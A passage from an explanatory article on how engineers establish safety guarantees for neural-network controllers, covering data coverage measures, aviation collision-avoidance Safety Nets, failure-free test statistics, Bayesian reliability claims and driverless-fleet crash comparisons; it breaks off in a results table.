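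Ma and colleagues train the controller both to perform its task and to make these proofs easier. They compared it with controllers from five other methods on seven simulated tasks. In CartPole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, their controller had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds of simulated time, while none of the others had one beyond 20 steps, or one second. In two drone tasks, controllers from two of the other methods had guarantees about as long as theirs, but only because they had learned to keep the drone almost in place. This made them safe but of little use, like the dosing network that could satisfy its specification with tiny doses.

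All seven tasks ran in simulation, so the calibration errors were again differences between a model and a simulator. The method would also work with recordings of a real machine, because it needs only data from runs, not the simulator's equations. However, it assumes that the controller can observe the machine's full state, and a controller that relies on a camera cannot do this.

### What each kind of bound assumes

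A Lipschitz bound is an assumption about the machine. If the bound is correct throughout the stated region, the guarantee holds for any plan within that region, no matter who chose it or how rarely its conditions occur. The measurements can come from anywhere in the region, though those near the plan help most. Exchangeability is an assumption about how the tests relate to use. It allows the error to change abruptly between neighboring states, provided that such changes are as frequent in calibration as they will be in use.

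The statistical guarantee therefore may not hold under a particular condition. Suppose 4% of the braking car's stops take place on wet cobbles, and the model's error exceeds the conformal bound on every one of them. If the bound holds on all other surfaces, it holds for 96% of stops, which satisfies the 95% guarantee. A passenger approaching wet cobbles would still be relying on a proof whose error bound never holds there. Engineers can calibrate separately for wet cobbles, but only if they have enough stops on that surface for a calibration set.

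Exchangeability can also fail because of the controller. A new braking policy takes the car through different speeds and tyre loads, so errors recorded under the old policy are no longer a fair sample of those to expect. Planning software that searches the model for the best route may pick one that looks best because the model is too optimistic there. Huang and colleagues note that exchangeability supports a claim about randomly drawn cases, but that a worst-case claim about one selected plan needs something more. They add that isolated single-step measurements can sometimes refute a Lipschitz bound but cannot refute exchangeability with future use. Records from the machine in service could test both assumptions.

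Ninety-nine stops of the car at a friction of 0.7 give a conformal bound for that friction but no guarantee at 0.5, however small the errors were. The engineers have to test at 0.5 unless they can justify a limit on how fast the error changes with friction, in which case a single accurate stop at 0.7 can be enough.

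## Whether the data cover the operating conditions

The braking car's operational design domain contains many combinations of speed, load and road surface, so engineers need a way to tell which of them still lack data.

Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied this problem for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the MLEAP project. Their final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), quotes the agency's definitions of completeness and representativeness. A data set is complete if it covers the whole operational design domain well enough for the intended use. It is representative if its key characteristics occur about as often as they do in real inputs. A third property is label accuracy, which means that the answer recorded for each example is correct. That answer might be "dent" for a photograph or the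 measured stopping distance for a braking test.

A data set can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose that out of every 1,000 real stops, 900 are on dry asphalt, 90 on wet asphalt and 10 on wet cobbles, and that three teams each record 1,000 stops:

| Team | Dry asphalt | Wet asphalt | Wet cobbles | Distance readings | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 300 | 300 | 5% too short | Complete |
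| B | 910 | 90 | 0 | 5% too short | Representative |
| C | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Correct | Accurately labelled |

Team B's proportions match real use to within one percentage point, but its data contain nothing about wet cobbles. Teams A and B would both record a 38 m stop as 36.1 m. This 1.9 m error is almost half of the proof's 4 m margin, and measuring more stops with the same instrument would not reveal it.

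A worst-case claim requires complete data, because the model may fail on a surface that is missing, while a claim about 95% of stops requires representative data. The MLEAP consortium describes a trade-off between the two, since developers have to over-represent rare cases for a network to learn them. Weighting can partly resolve this. If Team A counts each stop on dry asphalt as 2.25 stops, each stop on wet asphalt as 0.3 and each stop on wet cobbles as one-thirtieth, the three surfaces have the same shares in the weighted data as in real use. Team A has to know the operational profile to set these weights, and weighting can't help Team B, which has no stops on cobbles to count.

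### From a written domain to measurable factors

An operational design domain often begins as a sentence, such as "public roads in a temperate climate at up to 72 km/h". To measure coverage, engineers break the sentence into factors and divide each into a few values. For the car, the factors might be road surface, speed, load, tyre wear and brake temperature.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe two ways to choose the factors that define operating conditions for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One uses the network's own inputs, such as the distance and bearing of the other aircraft, with ranges from aviation standards. The other follows the car industry and adds weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. They use the first and treat the two as equivalent for their purpose, which is to make a network reproduce a table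 indexed by the network's inputs. That choice would leave a gap in a claim about collisions, because a pilot who reacts too slowly to a correct advisory can still collide with the other aircraft while every network input stays in range.

The boundaries between values also affect the result. The MLEAP consortium examined a table of 94.4 million situations for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It sorted them into four risk classes by distance between aircraft, with boundaries at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 ft. The class above 2,000 ft held 94.87% of the entries, and the class from 1,001 to 2,000 ft held none. The consortium blamed its own boundaries, which it had set without aviation experts. A table with 39 distance values would give exactly these shares if one value fell in each of the two nearest classes and 37 in the farthest. The shares therefore probably reflect the number of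 distance values in each class rather than how often aircraft come that close.

The consortium used the same method to judge the table unrepresentative, although it contains every combination of values on its grid. The consortium stresses that these judgments only demonstrate the method and do not measure the table's quality. Still, the case shows how a data set can cover its whole grid without resembling real traffic.

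### Counting combinations of conditions

A data set may include every surface and every speed but no stop at high speed on wet cobbles. Combinatorial coverage measures such gaps. With $k$ factors of $v$ values each, the coverage of combinations of $t$ factors is

$$C_t = \frac{\text{number of different } t\text{-factor combinations in the data}}{\binom{k}{t}\,v^t}$$

Five factors with four values each have $4^5 = 1{,}024$ full combinations but only 160 pairs of values, because there are ten ways to choose two factors and 16 pairs of values for each choice. Each stop covers ten pairs, so at least 16 stops are needed to cover all 160. Sixteen are also enough, because they can be chosen so that no pair occurs twice.

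Those 16 stops cover only 160 of the 640 three-factor combinations, or 25%, and 1.6% of the combinations of all factors. Aquaplaning, in which a tyre rides up on a film of water, typically requires standing water, high speed and worn tread together, so a test plan that covers every pair of conditions could still miss it.

The case for testing small combinations of factors comes from conventional software. In the early 2000s, Rick Kuhn and colleagues at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, studied failure reports. In the systems they examined, combinations of at most six factors triggered every failure, and one or two factors triggered most. Those failures came from faulty lines of code that a few conditions activate, and a neural network's errors need not follow that pattern.

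*Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman, Kuhn and Kacker, 2021) adapts the idea to compare two data sets. It measures the share of combinations in the new data that never occur in the training data. If recordings from a new town contain 90 of the car's 160 pairs, and 18 of those are absent from the training data, the share is 20%. The paper proposes using this share to predict how well a network trained on one data set will perform on another.

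Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tried coverage on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They report that it can select test sets that are hard for a network, training sets that make a network robust, and extra data for adapting a network to a new domain. The method needs no access to the network, so a company can use it when supplying data for somebody else's model. But an image of a digit has no obvious factors like speed or load, so somebody must derive them from the pixels. The title of *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) suggests that how well coverage predicts errors depends on these derived factors as well as on the data. Metric learning trains a transformation that puts examples of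 the same class close together.

These results support using combinatorial coverage to warn of missing data. They give much weaker support for trusting a network once coverage reaches 100%, because a pair counts as covered after a single example, regardless of how the network performs on it. Engineers would need at least 19 calibration stops for each of the 1,024 full combinations, or 19,456 in total, to set a separate 95% conformal bound for each combination.

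### Why grids fail for images

Engineers can also divide continuous inputs into a grid and count the occupied cells. With $n$ cells per axis and $d$ inputs, the grid has $n^d$ cells. Ten cells per axis give 100 cells for two inputs and 100,000 for five, the number of inputs in the vancomycin network. Even if a random sample is equally likely to land in any cell of the five-input grid, 100,000 samples leave about 37% of the cells empty, and filling all of them takes about 1.2 million samples on average. Real data cluster in common conditions, so they fill the grid even more slowly.

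The count is meaningless for camera images. An MNIST picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be $2^{784}$ possible pictures, a number with 237 digits. Nearly all of them look like static and don't need testing. The pictures that could occur in use are a tiny part of that space, and no formula identifies them. Developers can describe each picture by factors such as weather and lighting, and count those instead. Researchers have also tried to measure coverage inside the network.

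### Coverage measured inside the network

In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates. If $N$ is the set of units, $f(n,x)$ the output of unit $n$ on input $x$, and $\tau$ a chosen threshold, the coverage of a test set $T$ is

$$NC(T,\tau) = \frac{|\{n \in N : f(n,x) > \tau \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

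The idea comes from software testing, where testers count the lines of a program that their tests have run, because a line that has never run may hide a fault. Counting lines does not work for a network, which runs the same code for almost any input, so Pei and colleagues instead counted the units that their tests activated.

Later measures are finer, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several of them. One divides the range of outputs that each unit produced on the training data into $k$ sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Another counts outputs above or below that range, and a third counts the units that were among the most active in their layer for at least one input. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a different family, which is based on pairs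 of units in neighbouring layers. It checks, for example, whether a change of sign in the first unit has independently changed the sign of the second.

Experiments soon cast doubt on whether higher coverage means better testing. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared 25 measures across 100 networks and found that raising coverage did little to improve robustness. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated test sets with varying coverage. The sets with higher coverage exposed fewer errors, contained pictures that looked less natural, and led the network to favour some answers over others.

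Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared two ways of finding inputs that a network gets wrong. One searches for inputs that raise coverage. The other uses the network's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to push the answer towards an error. The gradient search was better at exposing errors, and retraining on its results made networks more robust. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* repeated the comparison with a larger network and sharper pictures, and confirmed the result.

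These studies mostly concern small, artificial changes to pictures, so they do not directly test whether neuron coverage can reveal a missing operating condition. A separate reason for doubt is that coverage depends on the network as well as the pictures. In the original figures from *DeepXplore*, the same 10,000 MNIST test pictures covered 57.7% of the units in one network, 76.4% in a second and 83.6% in a third. Coverage can also rise when testers add unnatural pictures that the system will never encounter.

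*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) continues work on coverage measures, grouping them by whether they concern a unit's main range of activity, the edges of that range or a whole layer. It still starts from the analogy between units and lines of code, which the earlier experiments had called into question. An unreached line is definitely untested behaviour, whereas an inactive unit may simply respond to something that never occurs in use.

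### What MLEAP found

The MLEAP consortium tried these and other methods on aviation data. According to EASA (2024), it aimed to find concrete ways to meet the agency's requirements for machine learning. It reviewed more than 80 publications and identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness.

One case was a network that finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. To check the labels, the consortium used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that differ from a network's confident predictions. It flagged three, and on inspection the human labels were better than the network's predictions in all three. The test put Cleanlab at a disadvantage, because most of the photographs came from the network's training data.

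The lightning collection had only 37 photographs: 28 for training, six for validation and three for the final test. The consortium plotted them with principal component analysis, which reduces each picture to a point on the plane that preserves the most variation. The points formed a tight cluster and a sparse cloud. The plot could not show whether lightning damage varies little and the data miss part of its range, or whether it varies widely and the data cover it poorly.

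The consortium then made 20 altered copies of each example. These filled in the plot, which the consortium interpreted as a likely gain in completeness. But after measuring the entropy of individual pictures, a statistic for their information content, it concluded that the copies mostly redistributed existing information. The entropy result seems more reliable here, because altering a photograph cannot add a kind of damage that nobody photographed.

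The consortium also measured neuron coverage for the lightning network at several thresholds. It concluded that the network had learned a robust representation, which suggested that the data were representative, at least across the three subsets. This is very weak evidence because the test set contained only three photographs, and any pattern of active units might reflect little more than those pictures.

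A second case was a system that transcribes radio speech between pilots and air traffic controllers. Women spoke in 25.3% of the recordings, but a worldwide survey had found that they made up 4.9% of pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians, so the consortium judged the data unrepresentative. The breakdown by role is more informative. Women spoke in 5.6% of the pilot recordings, close to the reference of about 5%, but in 49.5% of the controller recordings, against a reference of 20%. The surplus of recordings by female controllers could distort an estimate of the average error rate, but it does not make the data less complete. The consortium had no reference figures for accents and could not reach a firm verdict on them.

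Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in the executive summary of *MLEAP* that no method they tested could isolate even a few of the factors that influence data completeness and representativeness, and that experts had to interpret every result. The full report recommends combining several methods, some before training and some after. This helps if the methods fail in different ways, but two methods that use the same list of factors will both miss any factor the list omits.

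### Checking every point on a grid

Engineers do not need to sample inputs when a computer can list them all and has the correct answer for each. Christensen and colleagues built a system called a Safety Net for two such cases, both simplified, open-source versions of the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. One advises turns, and the other advises climbs and descents. Engineers computed the correct answers in advance from a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft and stored them in tables. A full ACAS X table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB. A network can store most of a table in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

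A Safety Net corrects those entries:

1. Engineers train the network on every entry in the table.
2. They run it on every entry and store the correct advisory wherever it gives the wrong one.
3. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point.
4. If that point has a stored correction, the system uses it. Otherwise it uses the network's advisory.

The engineers keep no separate test data, because the network never has to compute an output for a point outside the table. They want the network to memorise the data, which is usually a fault in machine learning. The system is correct even with a poor network, but it then has to store more corrections.

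| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in total | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections (approximate) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The totals and numbers of corrections can be calculated from the paper's figures. Both systems match their tables at every grid point, which testing only a sample of points could not establish. Both also fit in the flight computer's memory, and computing each advisory took less than 0.1 milliseconds on an ordinary workstation processor.

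The result between grid points depends on the rounding rule. The grid for turns has a bearing every 9°, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5°. At a distance of 7,000 ft, a 4.5° change moves the other aircraft's assumed position about 550 ft sideways, which is more than the 500 ft radius of the cylinder the MLEAP report uses to define a collision. Rounding is harmless where neighbouring grid points have the same advisory, but it can change the advisory near the boundary between "turn left" and "turn right".

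The original tables hold a score for each possible advisory, and the software fills these gaps by interpolating between the scores at nearby grid points. Christensen and colleagues trained their final networks to output only the best advisory, so those networks have no table scores to interpolate. A Lipschitz bound would not help with the advisory itself, which switches abruptly from one value to another.

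Formal verification can cover the space between points. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net by Damour and colleagues (2021), which divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes. A verifier checked that the network's possible advisories throughout each box were consistent with the table, and the system stored table entries for any box that failed. It covered only one value of the time to closest approach and one speed for each aircraft. Christensen and colleagues cover all the listed times, but only at individual points, and leave the extension to continuous regions for later.

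A system that matches its table perfectly also reproduces any mistake in the table. If the model behind the table assumes that pilots respond faster than they do, the Safety Net will reproduce the resulting advice and still score 100% accuracy. Christensen and colleagues say that the system learned from and was tested on "every possible scenario", but their evidence supports this only for scenarios on the grid of a simplified model. The system for turns fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 ft/s, whereas the full standard allows speeds from zero to 600 knots, or about 1,013 ft/s. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full grid with similar spacing would have about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 now.

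The braking car has no such table, because each entry would require a physical test. At ten minutes per stop, a grid of 53,792 points would take just over a year of testing day and night, and the brakes would wear enough in that time to make the first entries out of date before the last were finished. A simulator could fill the table quickly, but the Safety Net would then guarantee agreement only with the simulator. Such a table is also impossible for a network that takes camera images, because nobody can list all the possible inputs.

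### Conditions that nobody listed

All these measures count conditions from a list that somebody wrote. If the list for the braking car omits black ice, the data can reach 100% coverage without including any stops on black ice. The MLEAP report says that developers may be unable to list every test a partly self-driving car needs. It adds that an objective estimate of completeness requires knowing the full extent of what the system might encounter, which is uncertain.

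Hazard analysis partly addresses this problem by working backwards from the harm. Suppose the network commands full braking early enough according to its distance and speed readings. The car can then hit a stationary obstacle only if it decelerates too weakly, starts braking too late, or has a wrong reading. Black ice, spilled oil and wet leaves all weaken deceleration, so engineers can measure deceleration and ask how low it can fall, without naming every cause. They still need evidence for that lower limit, and the analysis depends on its assumptions. For example, it assumes that the obstacle is stationary, so a car that meets every limit could still hit a lorry rolling towards it. The method also works less well for a network that uses camera images, because no short list of physical quantities determines what the network will recognise.

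Engineers can also search the data for gaps. The MLEAP consortium applied a method called Maximum Uncovered Patterns to the air traffic recordings, looking for combinations of role, gender and accent with too few examples. It found too few examples of women with Italian, Portuguese and Chinese accents. The consortium suggests evaluating the system separately on such groups and using a risk analysis to estimate how much an error there would matter. But the search only combines attributes that somebody has already labelled, so it would not find a missing type of radio interference if the data had no labels for interference.

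A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates how often a system will meet conditions absent from its data, although it cannot identify those conditions. It divides the number of conditions seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 10,000 trips each involve one main road condition, and 30 of those conditions occurred only once, the chance that the next trip brings a new condition is about 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. A fleet making 10,000 trips a day would then make about 30 of them in conditions absent from its data. Someone must still recognise each new condition, because black ice logged as "wet asphalt" would not be counted separately. The trips must also be a fair sample of real use. Team A's data would not qualify, because the team chose how often each surface appeared.

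## What failure-free tests and operating records can show

The Turing–Good method estimates how often a car will meet conditions absent from its data, but not how often it will fail. Engineers can estimate the failure rate by running the system many times and counting the failures. In a safety-critical system they hope to count none, so they need to know how low a failure rate they can claim after a given number of runs without failure.

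### How many successes a claim needs

Suppose that every stop of the braking car fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the other stops. The probability that $n$ stops all succeed is then $(1-p)^n$. To claim that $p$ is below some limit $p_0$, engineers choose $n$ so that a car exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

$$(1-p_0)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{3}{p_0}$$

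A limit of one failure in a thousand requires 2,995 failure-free stops, and one in ten thousand requires 29,956.

This 95% confidence means that a car at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that the car meets the limit. The figure no longer applies if a team retrains the network after each failure and repeats the test until some version passes. If ten successive versions each fail on average once in a thousand stops, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

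The test also rejects many acceptable cars. A car that averages one failure in 2,000 stops, half the rate the limit allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 stops without a failure. If the engineers decide in advance to allow one failure, they need about 4,740 stops to support the same claim.

Independence matters as much as the number of stops. Suppose the team makes its 2,995 stops over 30 days, and success depends entirely on the day's weather and tyre temperature. The team then has 30 independent trials, which support only the claim that the car fails on fewer than 9.5% of days.

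### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, we count hours instead of trials. With a constant failure rate $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of surviving $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and 95% confidence again requires about $3/\lambda$ failure-free hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement for airliners, fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Demonstrating this by testing would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. The requirement is reasonable because it still allows about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

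In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours, so engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli then examined several ways to shorten the wait.

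One approach was to extrapolate from debugging. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers remove faults. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six rounds of repair. The fitted curve reached the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and each repair improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could be than the one removed.

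Running the tests faster than real time helps only some systems. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a system that receives one input a day could reach the target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so the same tests would take over a million years. Computers have since become much faster. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment is reliable, and whether the "oracle", the program or person that judges if each answer is correct, is reliable too.

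Running several programs and taking a vote can make failures much rarer if the programs fail independently, but that independence needs evidence. If each of three programs fails independently on one input in a million, two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are difficult for every programmer, and two neural networks trained on the same data probably share difficult inputs too.

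Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit by a Bayesian route, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and updates it on evidence. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A thousand good hours therefore give even odds on the next thousand, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million.

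None of this rules out extremely reliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini point to American telephone switches that reportedly stayed within three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. Their argument concerns what anyone can know before such a record exists. In their 2011 retrospective, they also deny having set a universal numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the testing budget.

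They suggest treating proofs and careful development as evidence that a program has no faults at all, rather than as evidence for a particular small failure rate. Bensalem and colleagues doubt this can work for neural networks, because failures are too easy to find. A network verified for one property can still make other mistakes, so engineers have to estimate how often it makes them.

### When the tests are drier than the roads

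Even a large number of independent tests can mislead if the test conditions occur in different proportions than in real use. Suppose the braking car fails on 1% of wet stops and never on dry ones. If 2% of test stops are wet, the failure rate in testing is $0.02 \times 0.01$, or one in 5,000. If 20% of stops in real use are wet, the failure rate in use is one in 500, which is ten times higher.

The car has a 55% chance of completing 2,995 such test stops without a failure. If it does, the team can correctly claim a failure rate below one in a thousand under test conditions, although the rate in use is twice that limit. If 20% of the test stops had been wet, the chance of passing would have been about 0.25%.

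A team that knows its operational profile can see the problem in its own data. About 60 of the 2,995 stops were wet, and 60 successes support only the claim that fewer than 4.9% of wet stops fail. If a fifth of real stops are wet, failures on wet roads alone could reach nearly one in every hundred stops. To support a claim of fewer than one failure per thousand stops in use, the team needs more wet stops, because adding dry ones would raise the total without lowering the 4.9% figure.

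Matching the known proportions does not remove the problem entirely, because the profile may leave out something that affects failure. Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody knew how to describe the "stress" an environment places on software well enough to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. Physics relates a tyre's grip to stopping distance, but engineers have no comparable theory of which inputs a network is likely to get wrong.

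### Bounds computed from the training data

Failure-free tests require data that the developers did not use for training. Learning theory offers another approach, a generalisation bound, which limits a network's error on new inputs using its error on the training data. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, define generalisation error as the probability that the network gives a wrong answer to an input drawn from real use:

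$$G = \sum_x \mathbf{1}[f(x) \ne y(x)]\,O(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer, $y(x)$ is the correct answer, and $O(x)$ is the frequency of input $x$ in the operational profile. The term in bold is 1 if the network's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.

The error rate on the training data, $\hat G$, usually understates $G$, because training chose the weights to make that error small. The simplest bound corrects for how many networks training could have chosen. If $H$ is the set of possible networks and $n$ the number of independent training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

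$$G \le \hat G + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every network in $H$ at once. A larger set of candidates makes it more likely that one of them fits the examples by luck, so the correction grows with the size of the set.

For modern networks the correction is very large. A network with 13,000 weights, about the size of one ACAS Xu network, takes 416,000 bits to store at 32 bits per weight, so $H$ contains up to $2^{416{,}000}$ networks. With 60,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the correction is 1.55, so the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 155%, which is useless. If the same network makes mistakes on 2% of 10,000 separate test examples, the same formula bounds its error rate at 3.2%, because the test data played no part in choosing the weights and $H$ therefore contains only one network.

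A more refined method, the PAC-Bayes bound, gives tighter results by replacing the number of possible networks with a measure of how far training moved a probability distribution over the weights from one fixed beforehand. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy applied it to networks that sorted MNIST digits into two groups. One of their networks, with random noise in its weights, had a test error of 3.4% and a bound of 16.1%. The bound was a considerable theoretical achievement because the network had far more weights than training examples, but a safety claim based on it would still have to allow for almost one wrong answer in six.

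Later bounds are tighter, partly because researchers use some of the data to choose the starting distribution. But sample size limits how tight any such bound can be. Suppose one kind of input makes up a fraction $p$ of real use and is missing from the training data. Nothing in the data then determines which of two possible answers is correct for that input, so the network may get it wrong. The chance that all $n$ examples miss this input is $(1-p)^n$, the same expression as for failure-free tests. A bound that uses only the examples and holds for every operational profile therefore cannot guarantee an error rate much below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Certifying an error rate of one in a million this way would require millions of examples.

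Generalisation bounds also assume that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data, so the wet-road problem affects them as it affects tests. The main practical advantage of these bounds is that developers can train on all their data. A separate test set, when available, usually gives a tighter bound with a much simpler argument.

### Letting a proof count towards the total

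None of the calculations so far use the formal proof, although an engineer with a verified braking network has some reason to expect a low failure rate before the first test. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use that expectation without overstating it. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that a conventional prior, such as one that treats every rate as equally likely, adds unjustified assumptions and can make the result dangerously optimistic.

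The conservative method requires only part of a prior. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that the car fails on no more than one stop in 10,000, and have no view about how the probability is distributed above or below that figure. The method then uses the complete prior that gives the worst result among all those that fit this partial belief.

Let $\epsilon$ be the failure rate in the partial belief, $\theta$ the confidence in it, and $p_{\text{req}}$ the higher rate that the safety requirement allows. To find the worst case after $n$ failure-free stops:

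1. Place all of the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$. Any lower rate would make the observed successes more likely and so strengthen the claim.
2. Place the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $p_{\text{req}}$. Among cars that miss the requirement, these are the hardest to distinguish from acceptable ones.
3. Apply Bayes' rule to the $n$ successes.

The confidence that the car meets the requirement is then at least

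$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p_{\text{req}})^n}$$

With $\epsilon$ at one in 10,000 and $p_{\text{req}}$ at one in 1,000, the number of failure-free stops needed for 95% confidence depends strongly on $\theta$:

| Prior confidence that at most 1 stop in 10,000 fails | Failure-free stops needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 1% | 8,373 |

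Here the 95% is a degree of belief that the car meets the requirement, so these figures do not measure the same thing as the 2,995 stops in the classical test.

Zhao and colleagues show how verification can provide a value for $\epsilon$. In their example, a network classifies a single number, and a verifier proves that its answer stays the same within a fixed distance of each labelled example. If all inputs are equally likely and the proven intervals cover 99.99% of the range, at most 0.01% of inputs lie outside them, so $\epsilon$ is one in 10,000. This holds only if the verifier is correct, the network classifies the examples correctly, and every input in an interval has the same true answer as the example at its centre. $\theta$ is the assessor's confidence that these conditions hold.

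An assessor can use the braking proof in the same way. Suppose its input set covers 99.99% of real stops, weighted by how often they occur. If the bridging assumption holds, the car can fail only on the remaining 0.01%. An assessor who is 90% confident in the assumption and in the other conditions of the proof can start from the first row of the table. The tests then need to cover only 830 stops, provided that evidence about tyres and brakes justifies that confidence.

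### How much of the conclusion comes from the prior

When the required failure rate is very low, the assessor's final confidence depends mostly on the prior. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the car fails at most once in ten million stops, and the requirement is at most one failure in a million. After 2,995 failure-free stops, the confidence rises only from 90% to 90.02%. Littlewood and Strigini found the same in their own example. Anyone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must already believe in a median close to a million before testing begins.

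At one in a thousand the tests contribute more, but an unjustified prior is still risky. If the bridging assumption is false and the car fails on one stop in a thousand, it has a 44% chance of passing the 830-stop test, compared with 5% for the classical test. The worst-case step protects against optimism about the parts of the prior that the assessor left open, but not against a stated $\theta$ that is too high.

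Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that setting $\theta$ rigorously is an open problem. They suggest structured methods for eliciting expert judgement and statistics on the reliability of verification tools. Such statistics were missing in 2011, when Littlewood and Strigini complained in a retrospective that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

Past comparisons between proofs and machines could supply a value for $\theta$. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all $n$ of its previous uses, and we started with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. A company that had checked the bridging assumption on eight earlier cars and found it true each time could justify a $\theta$ of 90%. A $\theta$ of 99% would take 98 cars. The formula also assumes that the new car resembles the earlier ones,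 and Littlewood and Strigini note that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software.

The objection limits what the method can support but does not invalidate it. A failure-free test of feasible length cannot establish a very low failure rate without other evidence. The method expresses that evidence as a number that someone has to defend, and an assessor who prefers 50% can see that the car needs 3,270 stops. The calculation also assumes independent trials, an unchanged system and a constant operational profile.

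### What driverless fleets have recorded

Vehicles in service meet each condition as often as it really occurs, which avoids the mismatch between testing and use as long as the service stays the same. But this evidence takes many miles to collect. In a 2016 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

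Commercial fleets can now cover that distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Injury crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so researchers can already compare driverless cars with human drivers on injury crashes.

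In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) at Waymo studied 56.7 million driverless miles to the end of January 2025. They compared Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers, matching vehicle types, road types and locations. In *Rise of the machines*, still a preprint in July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) at the independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

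| | Miles | Human comparison group | Crashes compared | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Same vehicle types, road types and locations | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% (87–99%) |
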